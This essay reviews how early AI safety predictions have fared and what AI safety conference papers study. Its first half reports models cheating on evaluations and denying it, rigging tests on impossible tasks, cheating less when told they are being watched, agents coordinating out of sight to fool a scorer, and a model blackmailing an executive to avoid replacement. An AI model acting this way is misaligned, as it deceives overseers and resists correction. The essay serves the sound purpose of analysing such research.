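Later in 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, published the example that made reward hacking famous. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race. On average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

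The general cause is a measure that stops tracking success once somebody optimises it, which economists call Goodhart's law. In an example from *Concrete Problems*, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans well and rewards it for using bleach, so the robot pours the bleach down the drain.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small grid worlds that an agent moves around in. Two standard learning algorithms earned plenty of the reward they received but failed to do what the designers wanted. The designers had expected this, because neither algorithm had a way to infer their intentions. Such tests are useful for comparing remedies, but they are poor evidence of foresight, because the people who predicted the failures also built the worlds that produce them.

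By 2026 the failure was appearing in tests built for other purposes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the capability evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, which ran each of five models 475 times, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. Models searched the internet for answers, attacked computers outside the task and probed the test software for leaks. Most models would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute cautioned that none of this implies that the models intend to deceive as a person would.

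In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat, as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Researchers put each model through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which it cheated. A model cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The researchers keep the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

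| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, a low average can hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The uncertainty is also large, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

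How often a model cheats depends heavily on the scenarios used to test it. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's tests, but on a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

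Another difference is that the boat's agent received its points during training, while an agent in Gray Swan's tests has finished training and receives no reward, so it is "reward hacking" only in a looser sense. The most likely explanation is that it learned the behaviour in training, when passing an automatic check did earn a reward. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

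Amodei and colleagues also predicted that an agent that had found an easy source of reward would not be inclined to stop. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some support from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94 percent cheated. Later, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a successful cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting a cheat did little to reduce cheating once other agents had seen it.

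*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant on purpose so that they notice when an agent exploits one. It warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. peralice's results come close to this. On one task with a planted opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had accidental flaws. The match isn't exact, because peralice told the model about the test, so it did not have to detect anything. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very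 tentative.

### Models that protect a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom had made a bolder prediction, that a system would protect its goal from people who wanted to change it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested something close to this. It gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal, and they included information the model could use to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rates but did not eliminate the behaviour.

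These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario left the model few other options and put the crucial facts side by side, as a writer does to make readers expect something. The company knew of no such case outside a test. Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it had written that the situation was real (55 percent) than when it had written that it was in a test (6.5 percent). This weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but it makes any rate measured in a laboratory hard to interpret.

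*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on 24 versions of a simple sorting task, which varied in difficulty, the threat the model faced and whether the prompt prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, agents often rigged the tests, sometimes despite an explicit prohibition, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failure. They were protecting their success at the assigned task, which is very different from Omohundro's robot defending its goal against its owners, though the agents and the robot both put an outcome ahead of an instruction.

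Outside such experiments, the bolder prediction remains largely unfulfilled. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from METR's own evaluations and other sources, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. In none of the 25 did an agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that it concerned machines capable of getting away with such behavior. But if the theory makes no predictions about today's models, the blackmail experiment can't confirm it either.

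### Do machines understand what people want?

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI whose goal was to make people happy might implant electrodes in their brains even though it fully understood that its programmers had not meant this, because its goal would be happiness as they had defined it. Critics often say that early safety researchers expected machines to misunderstand human values, and that language models proved them wrong. The simple version of this criticism is mistaken, since the AI in Bostrom's example understands what its programmers meant.

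In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful version of the charge. In his reading, MIRI's researchers had thought it would be very hard to get any usable procedure that judged outcomes about as well as a person does. GPT-4 came close, since it could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that he had never doubted that a capable machine would know what people value, and that the hard part was making it act on that knowledge.

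*Concrete Problems* is a clearer case because it roughly estimates how far off a solution was. The cleaning robot was meant to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but the paper also says that practical systems were still a long way from modelling people well enough to avoid side effects in general. This forecast was too pessimistic about what systems would know, since seven years later any good chatbot could explain why one doesn't throw away a colleague's phone.

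The prediction has held up better as a forecast about behavior. The agent that deleted another team's files could probably have said, if asked, that one should check before deleting shared files. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore describes a real problem, but it was less prominent in the early writing than he suggests. Much of that writing focused on how complicated human values are and how easily a programmer could leave one out, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the main obstacle was writing the values down.

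### Harms that were not on the list

Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, which they considered important but outside their subject, so it isn't fair to count these omissions as failed predictions. A better candidate is their claim that systems that only give advice typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm. Conversational assistants only give advice to most of their users, and people have since reported flattery, emotional dependence and lost skills. Gray Swan now tests models for sycophancy and for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, neither of which is on the 2016 list.

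Sycophancy counts as a predicted failure only if the paper's list is read broadly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses easily checked signals for judging a cleaning robot's work, including whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. A flattering assistant exploits that same signal, so sycophancy can be classed as a failure of oversight or as reward hacking. But fitting a known failure into a broad category is much easier than predicting it from one, and nobody reading the paper in 2016 would have come away expecting a machine that praises a bad business plan.

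No early list of failures gave much space to cheating that spreads among agents by example, as it did in Vaid's experiments. The 2016 paper mentions other agents mainly as parties that a robot might harm. Faisal reports that in the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scorer.

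User complaints give a rough idea of how common each kind of misbehavior is relative to the others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and a language model sorted them into categories that can overlap.

| Category | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
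| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |

These reports are unverified and come from places where programmers post, so they can't show how common each problem is. They also leave out cheating that users didn't notice. Still, reward hacking makes up a small share of them, and the second-largest category is miscellaneous problems. Whoever sorted the reports needed a new word, "overeagerness", for doing more than the user asked, although it resembles the side effects described in 2016.

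### Did the predictions help to cause the failures?

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, safety papers and essays about treacherous machines. If a model picks up from this material how an AI is supposed to behave, the predictions may partly cause the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A prediction that came true because models were trained on it would not be evidence of foresight.

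In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed, about 9 percent of the documents. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks, and the invented documents covered only situations from the article-based questions.

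| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The reassuring text had by far the largest effect. Extra text about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on questions it had covered, and did not raise it on the others. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so this rise is weak evidence that the model had learned to be malicious. The drop after removing text about AI is more relevant to the objection, because that text was what people had actually written.

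Because developers don't release models in this raw state, Tice and colleagues gave all four the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained with added text about aligned AI. Unexpectedly, the model trained with added text about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, in which case warnings about AI might do some good.

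Evan Hubinger had explained his doubts in the discussion of *the void* by imagining a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. He guessed that more discussion of misalignment might shift the odds toward the bad character by a couple of bits. Each bit doubles those odds, so if the good character had been 100 times as likely as the bad one, two bits would make it 25 times as likely. In his view, later training has a far stronger effect, so it determines which character people encounter.

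Another reader objected that later training can only choose between characters that behave differently during that training. A character that behaves well in training and badly afterwards would survive, so the early text might still matter. A third reader called for research on how long biases from early training last. Tice and colleagues found a 25-point gap after further training, which counts against Hubinger, but their further training was light by commercial standards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test leading models, the reasoning training such models now receive, or realistic work as agents.

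AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* supports Hubinger's view. It discusses an experiment in which a model did more reward hacking after researchers trained it on documents about the practice. The researchers used a short, concentrated round of extra training, which affects a model more than the same text scattered through its pretraining data. Every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the reward hacking. The group has a stake in whether such writing is harmless, because it also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI that escapes human control and one of the texts from which Tice and colleagues drew their questions.

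Self-fulfilment can't explain the oldest successful predictions. The boat-racing agent and the circuit that turned into a radio were not trained on text, and both exploited a faulty measure because doing so raised their score. The objection is much more plausible for the blackmail experiment, which put a model trained on many stories about threatened machines in a similar situation.

### What a fair test of foresight requires

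A prediction deserves credit only if it could have been wrong. The prediction that an agent that earns points for hitting targets will circle round them and never finish the race meets that test, but the prediction that AI will sometimes cause harm that nobody intended was bound to come true. Most entries on the 2016 list fall between these two. They describe a mechanism precisely but don't specify which systems will fail, how often, or by when.

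Anyone scoring the predictions must also count the ones people have forgotten. *Concrete Problems* is famous partly because so much of it came true. Suppose 50 papers had each predicted five failures and 60 of the 250 had occurred. Someone who read only the best paper might see five successes out of five, when the true rate was 24 percent. Nobody has compiled a complete record of AI safety predictions, and it would have to include those that are merely overdue. For those, the forecasters would need to say how capable a machine must become before its good behaviour counts as evidence against the prediction.

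Economists had known for decades that people game the measures used to judge them, and engineers who placed online advertisements had met the same problem in software. Either group could have predicted reward hacking without imagining a human-level machine, but they would have been less likely to predict that an agent would resist shutdown or protect its goal. An imagined endpoint therefore deserves the most credit for this last prediction, which so far has the weakest support outside the laboratory.

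Finally, a head start matters only if people used it. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can train much of the cheating away. Crediting the early lists with that would require tracing the best-scoring developers' training methods back to the lists, and companies publish little about those methods.

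## Which safety problems were studied, and who chose them

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more efficient and operated "at a higher and higher psychological level", as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. A community devoted to preventing something like this formed only in the early 2000s. By 2025 ten leading AI conferences were accepting more than a thousand safety papers a year, but most of these papers were about rather different problems from the one that worried Wiener.

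### How the picture of a coming AGI spread

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a study of the AI safety community. They called it an epistemic community, a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas include effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Members also worry about existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or suffer some equally permanent disaster. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

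Forums and career advice reach people before they choose a research topic. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers that other members have posted. By then the student has a view of which dangers matter most, and much of that view came from these few sources.

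Forecasts add urgency, because people who expect AGI within five years have a reason to drop other work instead of leaving the problem to the next generation, as they could if they expected it in fifty. Research papers give newcomers specific problems to work on, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016. A prize lets its sponsor choose the question and leave others to look for the answer, as the Fredkin Prize did in computer chess.

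Funding also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. According to Princeton CITP, the community's members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensures they keep contributing to the worldwide debate about AI.

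This research explains well how people come to share a picture of AGI. It is weaker evidence about which problems they go on to study, partly because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities, such as AI ethics, in the same depth. Other fields also have forums, prizes and famous papers, so without a comparison we can't tell which habits are specific to AI safety.

Other accounts also suggest a close-knit group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people which research would reduce existential risk the most, and told them not to defer to other people's opinions. This was sensible because people in a small community may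 name the same priority only because they all got it from one influential essay.

### Judging a field by its origins

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more hostile account of how AGI became a dominant goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their account. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the goal of AGI have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that racism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for the harm they do to marginalised groups. They urge researchers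 to give up AGI and work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

Even if this history is right, today's safety research need not have the same content. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson developed much of the mathematics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is at all informative about the people it covers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call it an oversimplification to treat safety researchers as uniformly committed to strong longtermism.

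The name AGI recalls the "g factor" of intelligence testing, and Hendrycks and colleagues based their test of AGI on a psychological theory. Given this history, a critic could reasonably ask whether the test has inherited a biased idea of intelligence, but would have to examine the test to find out. Likewise, anyone who wants to know what safety researchers work on has to look at their papers.

### What counts as AI safety

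To count safety papers, somebody must first decide what safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three answers.

| Conception | What makes a project AI safety | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | It aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Using AI to create new forms of political representation |
| Catastrophic | It deals with catastrophic risks from future AI | Reducing bias in a hiring program |
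| Engineering | It applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Philosophical arguments that AI would seek power |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the first. They think many safety researchers would say they accept it, but that these researchers often use the second in practice. Wikipedia's article also moves from the first to the second. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

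They argue that a good definition should explain why such different work belongs to one field, from philosophy about power-seeking machines to software that detects unusual inputs. The aim of reducing harm connects the two. A good definition should also help to reduce harm in practice, because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult. If those boundaries exclude bias and privacy, people may neglect research that would have prevented harm.

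The second argument depends on whether the broad definition of AI safety changes how funders divide their money. A funder could accept the definition and still spend everything on one danger. Similarly, putting cardiologists and road engineers in one profession because both prevent deaths wouldn't make a government divide its money better between hospitals and roads.

The broad definition also makes safety research harder to count, because it depends on a project's aim. Suppose two teams use the same method to study the inside of a language model, one to catch deception and the other out of curiosity. Only the first is doing safety research by that definition, but the abstracts of their papers might look almost identical.

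### How *Whose Safety?* sorted the papers

The most detailed count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI research deals with anti-Black racism. Silva and Oduro drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought takes the white, bourgeois man as its model of the human being. They therefore expected safety research to overlook harm to Black people, and stated beforehand which results would prove them wrong.

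They collected the main-track papers of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290. Language models then sorted these in two stages:

1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation of ordinary models, or everything else. When in doubt, it chose safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove a wrong paper but couldn't recover a lost one. It put 3,172 papers in safety and 5,202 in ethics.
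2. A later version of the model judged whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper or only a side note, and removed the side notes. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The model also gave each paper one main topic and recorded its methods and whether it mentioned harm to people.

Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety policies, most of which set no threshold for discrimination (NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies cover it). Silva and Oduro added rules for borderline subjects. They counted general research on how models work as safety, even if it used a toy model, but counted explanations for people affected by a decision as ethics. Attacks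 on language models counted as safety, attacks on ordinary image classifiers as reliability, and social bias in language models usually as ethics.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another company, Gemma 4, repeat the work on samples. They report both simple agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the two models agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance.

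| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Safety or ethics is more than a side note | 85% | 0.46 |
| Which group of topics the paper belongs to | 85% | 0.83 |
| The abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |

The last three decisions have the same 85 percent agreement but very different kappas. For the side notes, the figures imply that chance alone would produce about 72 percent agreement, since most papers passed, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.46. For the topic groups, chance would produce only about 12 percent agreement because there are many groups, which makes 85 percent much more impressive. The shares of different topics are therefore more trustworthy than the exact total of 2,182.

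One of the researchers also judged 131 cases where the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 96 of them. In the first stage, the original model was wrong in 18 of 30 disputed cases, always because it had kept a paper it should have dropped. This check can't catch papers that both models got wrong. A second judge with no stake in the result would have made it more convincing.

### What the safety papers were about

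The number of accepted papers on safety grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and safety papers outnumbered them in 2025.

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs made to cause errors) | 127 | 5.8% |
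| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Tests of harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| All other topics | 62 | 2.8% |

The first three topics account for 72 percent of the papers. Of the 28 papers on catastrophic subjects, 14 are about scheming and deception, 11 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, two are about control (keeping an AI safe even if it tries to cause harm) and one is about biological risk. Silva and Oduro were surprised to find so few papers on catastrophic subjects, given how prominent catastrophe is in the field's public arguments.

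Interpretability is the largest category partly because research on toy models was counted as safety research. But without the 761 interpretability papers, red-teaming and alignment training still make up 58 percent of the rest, and the catastrophic subjects make up only 2 percent.

Agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI pursued, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6 percent in 2025 (about eight). Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared, but theorists published roughly as much as before while hundreds of other people began working on language models.

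Of the safety papers, 246 (11.3 percent) mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics papers. A mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count, so a paper that warned only of human extinction would not be in the 11.3 percent. That share varied by topic, from 2 percent in interpretability to 22 percent in red-teaming and 46 percent in auditing.

Race appeared in eight safety papers, six of which mentioned it only as an attribute of a dataset. None named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the distinction between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts support their claim that safety papers neglect racial harm, but don't establish why. Safety papers rarely mention harm to any group of people, and they rarely deal with catastrophes either, so a general preference for studying models over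 people would produce much the same numbers.

### Why other counts look different

Other reviews of the field found different leading topics. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers about AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected with 11 influential ones, read the results and kept 383. The search ended on November 1, 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

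The papers were sorted into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred pictures or wrongly labelled examples. Lack of monitoring and badly specified systems came next. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contained the classic worries of alignment theory, including machines that resist correction or take control of their own reward signal, along with a few papers on existential risk.

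Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh took this as evidence against equating AI safety with existential risk. They argue that doing so puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general. Their review does show that plenty of other safety work exists. The proportions are less informative, because a search for "robust" will return many papers about noise, most of which Silva and Oduro would have classified under reliability.

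Which papers count as AI safety research depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used 216 keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers from many of the conferences that Silva and Oduro covered. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety. They classified only 27 percent of these as safety, and put 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics. They agreed with 81 percent of the ethics labels, which suggests that researchers share a clearer idea of AI ethics than of AI safety.

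Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would change these figures again. If all the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed counted as safety research, the total would be 6,408. Fairness and discrimination would be the largest group, at 28 percent, and interpretability would fall to about 12 percent. The true total would differ somewhat, since some ethics papers don't aim to reduce harm and some reliability papers do. Depending on the definition, one could describe the same six years of conferences as neglecting discrimination or as studying it more than any other danger.

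In all the studies, whether they cover 383 papers or 69,290, work on the dangers that alignment theorists described in the 2000s makes up a small part of the published research.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller also mapped which researchers had written papers together, and labelled each researcher as a safety specialist, an ethics specialist or mixed. They left out anyone with only one paper in the sample. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1 percent were between two specialists of the same kind.

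Their other figures show that this percentage covers only collaborations between specialists. Among collaborations involving a safety specialist, 73.5 percent were with another safety specialist, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, there were therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That gives (277 + 214)/591, or 83.1 percent, without counting any mixed researchers. Specialists do collaborate mostly within their own field, since random pairing would put the figure near 50 percent. But mixed researchers, who had used the vocabulary of both fields, made up 51 percent of the regular authors in the network.

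Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics specialists, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most research networks depend on a few people with many co-authors, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics specialists were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is better evidence that the fields are separate.

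In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 engaged with both and connected them, and 32 attacked the other field's position.

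Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper about one component of a neural network may not mention AI ethics because the subject isn't relevant to it. Forty percent of safety papers and 25 percent of ethics papers referred to the other field at least once, usually in passing.

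Safety and ethics researchers study many of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, though for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can challenge, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is hiding something. Only ethics papers dealt much with a person's right to contest a decision or with surveillance by employers, and only safety papers dealt much with machines that improve themselves, collusion between AI systems or life after the arrival of AGI.

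The divide between AI safety and AI ethics research matters in practice when a fix from one field creates a problem that the other studies. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's sample found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English. These papers all appeared as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could easily build the same fault into its next filter. None of the 59 papers that connected the two fields in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study dealt with technical robustness, where such conflicts often arise.

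### Fear, measurement or the product

Fear of a runaway AGI does not seem to have set the agenda directly, because few of the conference papers are on catastrophic subjects. Only 28 are, and adding those on agent foundations, multi-agent safety and scalable oversight brings the total to 197, or 9 percent. Some prominent people do put catastrophe first. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted by Silva and Oduro).

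This result rules out only a simple version of the explanation. A researcher who fears deceptive machines may well choose interpretability, because a machine that behaves well during a test might still be hiding its aims, and looking inside it could reveal them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this motive. Many of the 761 interpretability papers may have come from people who worry about AGI, and many others from people who just find neural networks interesting. The abstracts often don't reveal the motive, since 37 percent of safety papers describe no harm of any kind.

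The methods used in safety papers fit well with the explanation that researchers chose problems that were easy to measure. Automatic scoring appears in 93.8 percent of safety papers, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers. Only about 1 percent of safety papers study people, 0.8 percent use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent audit a system. A team that attacks a chatbot can report within hours what percentage of its attacks succeeded, whereas a study of how the chatbot affects its users may take a year.

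But measurement can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can also test for dangerous knowledge automatically, as they do with the WMDP benchmark, yet only 11 papers had dangerous capabilities as their main topic. Machine learning conferences also favour automatic scores on almost any subject. Silva and Oduro didn't collect the same figures for ordinary machine learning papers, so their data can't show whether safety research depends on these scores unusually heavily.

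The conversational assistant explains much of what remains. Red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards all suit a product that has to refuse some requests, and together they make up 43 percent of safety papers. The timing also fits, since safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2024, once researchers had had time to study ChatGPT and its rivals. But politicians and newspapers also began to take existential risk seriously in 2023, so the timing fits the first explanation almost as well.

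Access to models may help explain why so much safety research went into interpretability. A university group can download a small model and examine every number inside it, but it can't watch a company's internal agents at work. The rise of chat assistants doesn't explain this focus, because "understanding" work, most of it interpretability, already accounted for 56 percent of safety papers in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

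It is also doubtful that the community Ahmed and colleagues described chose most of these topics. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's sample, 78 percent had written only one of its papers. Some may have published other safety papers elsewhere, but many were probably students and machine learning researchers who worked on safety only once. Silva and Oduro found that 97 percent of safety papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences, where authors have to satisfy reviewers who may have no interest in AGI.

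The idea of a coming AGI probably helped make safety a respectable subject and attract people and money. The product, the available models and the conferences' preference for automatic scores seem to have had more influence than that idea on what a typical paper studied. The evidence for this second claim is stronger, because the counts cover the topics of papers and not why people entered the field.

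### What conference papers leave out

Conference papers are a poor sample of research on catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro excluded journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, and *AI Safety for Everyone* also left out the forums where many alignment researchers publish first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a preprint, and much of the best-known evidence about misbehaving agents was also published outside the conferences' main tracks, including Anthropic's blackmail experiment, METR's reviews of company risk reports and the UK AI Security Institute's study of cheating.

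Silva and Oduro also excluded conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of models appear. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* appeared in one of these tracks. They assigned each paper only one main topic, so a paper that used interpretability to detect deception might count only as interpretability. Researchers may also leave work on biological risk unpublished to avoid helping an attacker. This suggests that the count of 28 is too low, though nobody knows by how much.

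Even the sample with preprints from 35 laboratories contained little on some subjects. Of the 163 papers in which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some real connection between safety and ethics, only six discussed whether AI systems that are safe separately are also safe together. One reason may be that alignment theorists have tended to picture a single machine, but it is also easier and cheaper for a university group to study one model than a thousand interacting agents.

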